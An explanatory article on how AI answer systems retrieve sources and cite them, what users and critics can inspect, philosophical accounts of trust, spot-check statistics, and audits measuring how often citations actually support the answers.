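# What users can verify about AI answer systems: sources, limits and trust

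## What is an AI answer system, and which parts of it can be inspected?

An AI answer system, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer in prose. The answer comes from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most answer systems search the web first and link to some of the pages they find. A conventional search engine returns a list of pages, and the reader has to pick one, find the relevant passage and interpret it. An answer system does these steps for the reader, which saves time but makes mistakes in them harder to notice.

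The usual design is called retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval step searches the web or a collection of documents and passes selected text to the model, which then generates the answer. *IF-GEO* (2026), a paper on how publishers adapt their pages to these systems, traces the design to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2020. Google's version, according to its guide for website owners, uses the ordinary Search ranking to fetch current pages from the Search index, and the AI features draw on specific information in those pages.

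Without retrieval, the model relies only on what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric memory because the information is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), this memory is weak on recent events and obscure facts, while outside documents are easier to update and audit.

### One question, step by step

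Web pages give different answers even to a simple question like "When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public?" OpenAI uses nearly the same question as a sample in its developer documentation. DW's *Happy Birthday, Eiffel Tower!* dates the inauguration to 31 March 1889 and the public opening to 15 May. EBSCO's *Eiffel Tower Opens* gives 31 March for the public opening, and Rediff's *On This Day, Eiffel Tower Was Open To Public* (2025) gives 6 May. DW is probably right, since it is the only one of the three that distinguishes the inauguration from the public opening. On 31 March the lifts were not ready, and Gustave Eiffel climbed the stairs with a few companions to raise a flag. The 6 May date may come from confusion with the World's Fair, which opened in early May.

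The system may not search at all. With OpenAI's current search tool, the model decides whether to search based on the prompt, and Google says Gemini does the same. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 80 real ChatGPT prompts from a dataset assembled in February 2026 by his employer, which sells AI-visibility services. He found visible search queries for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and he does not claim it represents ChatGPT use in general, but it suggests that the system could easily answer a plain factual question from model memory. The user's main clue would be a lack of citations.

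If the system runs a search, the search engine usually receives different words from the ones the user typed. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and it may add the user's approximate location or saved memories. If a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in 13 runs up to 7 October 2026, and recorded the searches. ChatGPT's model split each question into about four queries and kept 43% of its words. The queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%.

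If a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public were rewritten as the search query "Eiffel Tower inauguration date 1889", it would lose the key words "to the public" and favour pages about the March inauguration. OpenAI's help page includes instructions for opening the sources but none for seeing the queries.

The search then runs over an index, a prepared store of documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an index that supports both exact matches, for names and numbers, and matches in meaning, for paraphrases. The results are then ranked, and OpenAI says only that ChatGPT uses "multiple factors" to do this. EBSCO's page might rank above DW's, or DW's might not appear, and the user couldn't tell from the screen. The user also can't recover the list by typing the question into Google. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT's model retrieved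 were absent from Google's top 50, even for the model's own rewritten queries.

The system then selects passages, often by splitting documents and scoring each passage separately, as in the test system that *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes. The model's input also has limited room, and *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites evidence that this limit, together with a second round of ranking, can remove pages that a broader search had found. Splitting a page can also separate a passage from information needed to interpret it. The opening lines of DW's page give the May date, while the paragraph below them mentions only 31 March. A system that kept that paragraph but dropped the opening lines would give the model the wrong date, even though it had found the right page.

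The system now joins the passages, the question and the system prompt into one long text. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Users do not normally see it, though some developers publish theirs. An instruction to answer in a single short sentence could make the model leave out the difference between inauguration and public opening. The model generates the answer from this combined text, and may give the wrong date even when the text contains both.

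Readers can easily infer too much from a citation. Through an API (the interface that programs use in place of the app), both OpenAI and Google return each citation as a web address and the part of the answer it covers. In Google's sample response about the Euro 2024 football final, one address covers the sentence on Spain's win and another covers the sentence on its record fourth title. The citation doesn't quote the page, so readers have to check for themselves whether the page supports the sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that it often did not. A link is also weak evidence that the model used that page to write the answer. Google says that its models identify more supporting pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode while a response is still being generated. Developers who use xAI's API can turn off inline citations, which leaves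 a list of sources that aren't linked to particular statements.

Filters can be applied before or after the system writes an answer. A developer who builds on OpenAI's search tool can restrict results to up to 100 domains, or block up to 100. One sample request in the documentation, about a diabetes drug, blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Operators can also screen the finished answer and withhold it. An answer about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, but a domain filter could remove DW from the results, and the user would see no sign of the removal in the answer.

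### Why retrieved text and model memory run together

The model has no built-in way to separate what it has just read from what it already knew. *Memory in Large Language Models* explains that retrieved documents enter the same input as the question. The model computes each next word from that whole input and its weights together, and the output doesn't show where each word came from. In the sentence "Gustave Eiffel's tower, then the tallest building in the world, opened to visitors on 15 May 1889", the date could come from a retrieved page and the rest from training, but a link at the end would appear to support the whole sentence.

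In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu said there was no easy way to know how much of a response rested on the search results and how much the model had produced by itself. Chen and Koudas have since made a rough estimate for brand names. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand that the user had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. This figure somewhat overstates the role of the model's memory, because the model consulted about 26 pages per question and cited 3, and the brand could have appeared on one of the others. Tannenbaum also found brands in answers without citations, and for similar reasons does not treat them as proof of recall from training.

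In a cleaner test without search, Chen and Koudas gave the model fixed product profiles and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same profile reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, so what the model had learned about the names affected the result.

A model's memory also affects what it retrieves. When ChatGPT's model recommended a brand for a question without searching, it included that brand in its search queries for the question in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for brands it had not recommended. These were commercial questions, which leave a model more room for preferences than a date does, so the percentages should not be applied to the Eiffel Tower example. But a model that has learned "31 March 1889" could still put that date into its query and retrieve pages that agree with it.

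### Four layers open to inspection

The parts of an AI answer system can be sorted by how far they are from the user. The answer and its citations are nearest. The retrieval trace comes next. It is the record of the searches made and the pages found, opened and passed to the model, whether or not the answer cites them. The configuration is further back and consists of the system prompt, the index, the ranking method and the model version. The model, with its training data, weights and internal computation, is furthest away. The table shows the normal situation for a commercial system in late 2026.

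| Layer | Ordinary user | Outside critic | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations | Reads the answer and opens the links | Can also repeat questions in bulk and, through an API, see which words each citation covers | Can also study logs of real use |
| Retrieval trace | Cited pages, sometimes other relevant links | Through OpenAI's API, usually the queries, plus a full list of addresses; through Google's, the queries and the cited pages | The full record, including the passages that reached the model |
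| Configuration | Own settings, such as location and memory; often the model's name | The model version and settings chosen in the API; the product's system prompt only if published | Everything except what an outside search provider controls |
| Model | Only its answers | Only its behaviour if the model is closed; the weights if they are open, though seldom the training data | Data, weights and every intermediate number, but no ready way to read their meaning |

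A critic can inspect less than the critic's column suggests. OpenAI's source list consists of web addresses, so a critic can learn that the model consulted DW's page, but not whether the text it received included the sentence about 15 May. The API and the consumer app may also differ, as Chen and Koudas warn about their own replay, so the critic may be examining a similar system rather than the one people use. Google likewise notes that two of its own products, AI Mode and AI Overviews, may use different models and techniques and show different links.

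"Developer" can mean either of two parties. The company that trains the model and runs the service can see nearly everything. A firm that builds a product on another company's API can see its own system prompt and domain filters, but knows little more than a critic does about the index, the ranking or the weights. Even the large companies can't see some parts. For example, OpenAI may send its Enterprise and Edu customers' search queries to Bing, whose ranking belongs to Microsoft.

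Having access to the deepest layer, the model's parameters, doesn't mean understanding what is stored there. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes this parametric memory as often less transparent than external storage and harder to edit safely. If a model has learned the wrong opening date, its developer can't look it up in a table of facts and correct it.

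### Transparency, inspectability and verifiability

Transparency means that somebody discloses information about the system. Inspectability means that somebody can examine the system itself. Verifiability means that somebody can check a particular claim. Writers on this subject often use these three words as if they were interchangeable.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. OpenAI's remark about "multiple factors" is a disclosure, but it contains little detail and gives outsiders nothing to examine. Anyone can download and study open weights, yet a developer's claim about why the model gave a certain answer may still be impossible to check. A reader can use a good reference book to verify the date the Eiffel Tower opened without knowing anything about the AI system that supplied the date.

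The research on citations took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Wikipedia's policy says readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable source, and the editor who adds the information is responsible for showing that it does. An older wording of the policy made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth".

Liu and colleagues borrowed the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia but changed what it requires. Their standard is stricter about coverage because every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic". Wikipedia requires inline citations mainly for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Their standard is looser about source quality, since a citation passes if the page supports the statement, even if the page is unreliable. Wikipedia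 requires reliable sources and asks editors to present the different accounts where those sources disagree. The burden of checking also moves to users, because an answer system has no editor who must justify each addition. OpenAI's help page advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

Suppose the system answers "31 March 1889" and links to EBSCO. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the answer is fully verifiable because it has a citation that supports it. But if DW is right, the date is wrong, and a reader who checks only the EBSCO link will find no reason to doubt it.

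## Why would being able to inspect a system justify trusting it?

A reader can check the EBSCO link and still be misled, so trusting a system because it can be inspected needs an argument. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several, but they disagree about what trust is and whether looking inside a system helps people judge its answers.

### Evidence that a reader can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that we should aim for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", not for more trust. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, but they misplaced it. To place trust intelligently, people need evidence to judge who is trustworthy.

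In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that evidence for trusting someone should concern their honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and usually a particular claim or commitment as well. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Neither figure helps a patient decide whether to believe one doctor about one diagnosis, and a survey on whether people "trust AI" wouldn't help an individual user either.

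Outsiders can seldom observe competence directly, so they look for indirect signs. A shopper who knows little about computers can still judge the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Audits can supply such signs too, but O'Neill is scathing about much of what institutions publish in the name of accountability. Full reports are too hard for most people to read, and school league tables are easy to read only because they treat exam marks in all subjects as equivalent. She notes that polls generally showed public trust falling during the decades when accountability rules grew stricter. That correlation could have many causes, and she grants that real malpractice is one. Her narrower point is that information people can't assess gives them no basis for placing trust, and this doesn't depend on the correlation.

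By this standard, a citation is more useful to an ordinary reader than open weights, because most people can compare a sentence with the passage it cites, but hardly anyone can interpret the billions of numbers that make up a model.

People may also have good evidence but trust a system for some other reason. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) address this problem in their definition of warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call an AI model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a specific behaviour the user expects, if the model is capable of keeping to it. Trust is warranted if that capability caused it. For instance, a company with a large budget may produce both an accurate model and a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of the polish would go on trusting it if its accuracy dropped, so the trust is unwarranted even while the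 model is accurate.

Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model worse or better, and measuring it again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. For an answer system, they could keep the number and look of the links but replace the pages behind them with irrelevant ones. If trust stayed the same, the links would have been raising it through appearance alone, as a polished interface does.

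A user can have warranted trust in one contract, such as "each citation supports its statement", but not in another, such as "the date is right".

### Checking as the opposite of trust

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes that checking will build trust. Baier describes trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, with some discretion in how they do it. The person who trusts accepts a risk of harm and counts on the other's good will, which is why Baier separates trust from reliance. For example, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

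Baier (1991) calls trust "an alternative to vigilance" in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the idea with someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, but then secretly follows the car the whole way. By the end of the journey, the follower no longer seems to trust the driver.

On this account, a reader who opens every link has stopped trusting the system and is using it as a search engine. Baier also thought that scrutiny could damage trust, calling it "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy. Inspection might then replace or damage trust, but it would be odd to say that it justified trust.

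One reply is that Baier was writing about trust between people, or between people and bodies such as firms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Karen Jones's view that we can rely on machinery but not trust it, because trust requires something with a will. It also describes Paul Faulkner's less demanding notion of "predictive trust", which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do what is needed. If that belief proves wrong, it is appropriate to feel disappointed but not betrayed. In most cases, trusting an answer system probably means something like this, and evidence doesn't undermine trust of this kind. But a user who lets Google or OpenAI choose and rank the sources is giving a firm the kind of discretion Baier had in mind.

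Baier thought it usually foolish not to mix trust on some matters with checks on others. A surprise visit to a new babysitter would be offensive, but an arranged phone call during the evening is sensible. A builder whose client queries every move may refuse to finish the job. Officials face only infrequent audits, and she says the hard questions are about details such as when those audits should take place. So a reader can check some answers and trust the rest because of those checks. O'Neill makes a similar point in a lecture on a University of Cambridge site. She says that people don't need to trust when they have guarantees or proofs.

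Baier also proposed a moral test that fits citations rather well. A trust relationship is decent if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to maintain it. A company that expects readers to open links and report errors can say so without losing anything. If it instead counts on the links to reassure readers who will never open them, those readers would probably stop trusting it if they found out, and the relationship is corrupt by Baier's test.

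### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Computer scientists came to this question after a series of disappointing experiments with AI systems that explained their recommendations. They had hoped the explanations would help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, but often the explanations just made people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these results by arguing that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

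Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must either believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can quickly trace it to check that it works. The person can then accept the routes that work and concentrate on the remaining mazes. Together they can do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

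In Fok and Weld's example, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the person still has to read to the end of the review to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. So clean a split is suspicious, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The experiments also predate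 today's answer systems. Still, the pattern would be hard to explain if insight into an AI's reasoning were enough to improve decisions.

A factual answer with a good citation is more like the maze than the film review. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is asked where Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence that says so. They add that the text must come from a trusted source, a condition the EBSCO link does not meet.

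A false route doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a link that fails to support a statement doesn't prove the statement false. A route to one exit also hardly helps a person who wants to know which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture, without having tested it, that the person would need to see the shortest routes to all three. People ask answer systems many questions that require such comparisons. A link to the price of one broadband plan can't show that the plan is the cheapest, because the reader would also have to see the prices of the other plans, including any that the system never retrieved.

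More controversially, Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the AI reached its answer. DW's page can establish the May date even if the model never used it. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. This is a large concession for answer systems, because most users will come back with another question.

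### Relying on a record instead

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, sets out ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithmic systems to account. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and a company can hide an important fact among many trivial ones. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and do something about it. Because systems change, a disclosure may describe a version that no longer exists. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine people, institutions and code together than look for the truth in the code alone.

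Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that whether a medical AI proves accurate in careful tests matters more than whether it can explain itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded right. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue similarly in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a result deserves belief if a reliable process produced it. They say the evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures.

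Jacovi and colleagues allow for this view. They call trust "intrinsic" when it comes from a reasoning process that the user understands and finds sound, and "extrinsic" when it comes from the system's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Both kinds can be warranted. Fok and Weld also think a person who is right 60% of the time can reasonably defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time.

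London and the others are largely right about the model itself, since almost no user could judge it by inspecting it. A good record is less adequate for judging an answer system as a whole, partly because it is an average and doesn't show which answer is bad. Fok and Weld point out that someone who simply defers to the party with the better record can never do better than that party.

The record also has to match the system in use and the questions people ask it. Jacovi and colleagues require test cases that resemble future ones and conditions that do not change much. Unlike aspirin, an answer system can change overnight when it gets a new model, index or ranking method. Chen and Koudas found that even two runs on the same day produced mostly different search queries.

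Then somebody has to find out which past answers were right. Doctors can observe the outcomes of a drug trial, but a wrong opening date has no comparable visible effect. The answers must be compared with good sources, and working citations make that much easier. London could accept this without giving up his position, because the comparison doesn't require looking inside the model. So the two camps are closer than they first appear, since both need answers that people can check. They disagree about how much the layers behind the answer add. Ananny and Crawford's worry about the burden on individuals is harder to answer, because a link offers no protection if nobody has time to open it.

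### What a spot check proves

The size of that burden can be worked out. Suppose a reader picks n citations at random and finds that every one supports its statement. If a share b of the system's citations is bad, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − b)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of b at which this chance falls to 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Citations checked, all good | 95% upper bound on the bad share |
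|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all 20 citations a user checks are good, nearly one in seven of the system's citations could still be bad. If the true share of bad citations were above 14%, 20 good citations in a row would turn up less than about 5% of the time. If one of the 20 were bad, that upper bound would rise from 14% to about 22%.

Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 checks, or about two hours at two minutes each. Even then, if 5% of citations were bad and errors were independent, about a third of answers with eight citations would contain at least one bad citation.

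Checking a small sample is a much better way to detect a terrible system than to confirm a good one. If 30% of the citations were bad, 20 random checks would find no bad ones less than once in a thousand times. A reader who makes those checks, and would trust the system less after a failure, has something close to warranted trust in its citations.

All of this assumes random sampling, but people tend to open the first link, the one attached to a surprising claim, or a site they already know. A reader who checks only familiar sites may overestimate how reliable the citations are, and one who looks for dubious claims may underestimate it. To use the formula properly, the reader would have to number all the citations in a set of answers and pick from them at random. It's also safer to take one citation from each of 20 answers than five from each of four, since mistakes may cluster within an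 answer.

The bound applies only to the kind of question sampled and to the system as it was at the time. A user who finds twenty good citations on French monuments has learned little about the system's citations on drug doses. The check also doesn't cover uncited statements or whether the cited pages are right.

### When other people do the checking

Few readers will make 59 checks, but they may not have to if other people are checking too. O'Neill argues that other people's trust is no evidence that trust is deserved, and answers the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong with "they jolly well can". But if some of those people have checked, their findings are evidence.

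If each reader of a shared page, such as an encyclopedia article, independently has a one in ten chance of checking a particular reference, the chance that at least one of 50 readers checks it is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. With ten readers, it is about 65%. The one in ten rate is only an illustration, but it is close to the rate in a March 2024 experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in which participants checked 9.8% of cited ChatGPT answers (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025).

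The 99.5% chance of a check is higher than the chance that other readers are protected, because a check helps them only if the checker notices the mistake and then corrects it or reports it where they will see. If one checker in five does that, only 2% of readers make a useful check, and the chance of at least one among 50 readers drops to 64%. Readers may also skip the check because they assume someone else has made it, so a popular page is well checked only if enough of its readers stay suspicious. If the checking rate fell to 1% for that reason, the chance of at least one check, useful or not, would be only 39%.

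An answer that a system writes for one person has only one reader, so at the same rate, the chance that anyone checks it is 10%. Other people can read the cited pages too, and may well have checked DW's dates. But nobody else sees this particular sentence to compare it with DW's page, and someone who asks the same question may get a different sentence with different links.

Logging or sharing the answers can restore some of the protection. A user might publish an answer for others to criticise. A developer might keep a log and let an outside auditor draw 59 citations from it at random, which would also solve individual readers' sampling problem. If thousands of people are given the answer that the tower opened on 31 March, one reader's report could lead to a fix for all of them, provided somebody collects the reports and acts on them. Mistakes that occur only once are unlikely to be reported,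 but a random sample would still include them in proportion to how common they are as a group.

Logs put privacy at risk, since people ask answer systems about their health, money and marriages. Users would also have to trust the auditor, and O'Neill concedes in the lecture on the University of Cambridge site that there is no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians. But users could ask the auditor for a few facts that a non-expert can assess: how many citations the auditor checked, how random selection was used to choose them, and how many failed.

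## Does the cited source support what the answer says?

Auditors need to define a failed citation before they can count failures. Most audits of answer systems build on two measures that Liu and colleagues defined in 2023. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

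### Recall and precision

Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower makes four statements and has five citations.

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The inauguration took place on 31 March 1889 | 2 | Both do | Yes |
| B. The tower opened to the public on the same day | 1 | Yes | Probably not |
| C. It was then the tallest structure in the world | 2 | Neither does | Yes |
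| D. Building it took a little over two years | 0 | – | Yes |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, A and B, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%.

Neither number measures whether a source is true. Statement B counts as a success on both, although the EBSCO page it cites is probably mistaken, while C and D count as failures despite being true.

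A developer can also improve either number without finding better evidence. Removing C's two links would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Deleting statement D would raise recall to 67%. Liu and colleagues point out that a system that cited every page on the web after every statement would have high recall but very low precision. For this reason they report both measures, along with a combined score called F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 55% here.

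Liu and colleagues use a separate rule for citations that support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count as correct. If a third citation supported the whole sentence by itself, the two partial ones would no longer count as correct.

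The result also depends on how the auditor divides the answer. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, so a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim fails. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, a tool that uses a language model to split medical answers into separate medical facts, so the same sentence would get half credit.

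Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people rated the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in an answer (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). These figures are out of date, since they describe products from the first months of AI search.

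The raters also judged how helpful the answers seemed. Precision and perceived helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96, close to the minimum of −1, so products with more helpful-looking answers tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a product that copies sentences from a page will usually cite that page correctly, but the copied sentences may have little to do with the question. The test covered only four products, so a few design choices could easily have produced the correlation.

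### Scoring by a second model

Human rating is slow and expensive, so many later audits use a second language model to do the rating. The underlying test comes from AIS ("attributable to identified sources"), a framework by Rashkin and colleagues. A rater puts "According to the cited pages" before the statement and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, automated this kind of yes-or-no judgment with a model that classifies whether one text implies another.

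*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent audit of whether cited sources support an answer's statements. A model splits the answer into statements, and a separate tool downloads the text of every source. The auditors then use two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that a model judges to support it. A citation counts as accurate if the same cell is ticked in both grids. The audit took about 80,000 judgments, far more than the researchers could have paid people to make.

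The judge makes mistakes. On 100 checks, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automatic method exactly matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did better, with a kappa of 0.858 on 200 examples, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The paper gives ALCE's figure as 0.525.

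Two annotators working separately for Hirsch and colleagues didn't fully agree with each other either (kappa = 0.71), so some of the judge's apparent errors are probably cases on which reasonable people differ.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a failure rate. Suppose it catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 10% of one system's citations are bad, its measured failure rate will be 18% (9% correctly caught plus 9% false alarms). If 30% of another system's citations are bad, its measured rate will be 34%. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, but it nearly doubles the better system's failure rate and shrinks the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 16.

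The judge may also receive different content from what a reader sees. About 15% of the URLs in DeepTRACE returned an error, often because of a paywall or a missing page. A number that appears only in a chart may be lost when software converts the page to plain text, and the judge will then reject a citation that a reader would accept.

### Audits of general questions

The audit by Seo and colleagues is the largest of the recent ones described here. In March and April 2026 they sent 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They used the companies' APIs with search enabled. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded 761,495 citations on a five-level scale:

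1. The page supports none of the claim.
2. The page offers only tangential evidence.
3. The answer reverses the claim, or states a hedged claim as unconditional.
4. The answer leaves out an important qualifier.
5. The page supports everything.

Levels 1 and 2 count as failures, and 30.6% of the citations were rated at one of these levels. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model, and GPT-5's rate was 42.3%.

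Oddly, a reversed claim passes. Seo and colleagues reason that the source at least contains the claim in some form, so a reader who opens the page can notice the difference. This doesn't help readers who don't open it. But the middle levels were rare, so the choice probably has little effect on the total.

The gaps between companies were much larger than those between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, for example, differed by less than a percentage point. Seo and colleagues attribute the gaps between companies mainly to each company's search infrastructure, but some of the variation may come from the measurement. Anthropic's and Google's APIs return the cited passages as separate blocks. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues took a window of two sentences around each link, which may include a sentence the link was never meant to cover and could make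 these companies look worse. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations and its standard model on 34.1%. The window is less likely to explain that difference, since both models went through the same procedure.

Seo and colleagues evaluated only the pages they could download, which covered 63.2% of the citations. They call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and social media were the hardest sites to download. This argument is stronger for their separate measure of source quality than for whether a source supports the answer, because a forum thread may be a poor source for a medical claim and still contain the claim the answer attributes to it.

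Citation failures can be hard to spot from the answer alone. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations failed.

### Audits of deep research

Deep research products run many searches and write a long report, so citations have more chances to go wrong. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested products from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft and Google in 2025 and found that 40–80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. They also report that 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep research answers had no support in the listed sources. Both figures can be right only if Perplexity's accurate citations were concentrated on a tiny share of its statements.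 That is possible, but the study's automated judge agreed only moderately with people, so the 97.5% figure is somewhat doubtful.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for where the mistakes enter. They examined Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are language models with separate jobs. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, to separate new mistakes from those passed on by earlier agents.

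Searchers that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sampled sentences. When AI-Q's searcher summarised all the documents for a query together, the rate was 62.0%. Combining sources seems to be much harder for these systems than summarising one.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose at the orchestrator. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning sentences that its material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation. When a sentence has no supporting link, readers of the report can't tell whether the system invented it or whether it is a sound finding that lost its reference.

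Developers can fix some failures without a better model. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it original snippets in place of the researcher's notes. Recall rose by about five percentage points and precision by three to seven. The study used only 20 research tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### Audits of news and health answers

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search products on a simpler task. Its researchers gave each product 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got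 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use an answer system this way. The test is better evidence of how well these products could identify a source than of how well their ordinary citations supported their answers.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC asked more ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* puts the number of answers at 2,709, while the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* puts it at more than 3,000. The EBU's October press release (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing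 problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

Gemini considerably raised the average rate of significant sourcing issues in the EBU and BBC report. Its rate was 72%, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall rate of 31% doesn't describe any of the four very well.

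Health audits often examine references that a chatbot supplies on request, which differ from links found by a search. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok for an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, a judgment about their medical content, not citation support. The researchers also asked for scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The references had a typical completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

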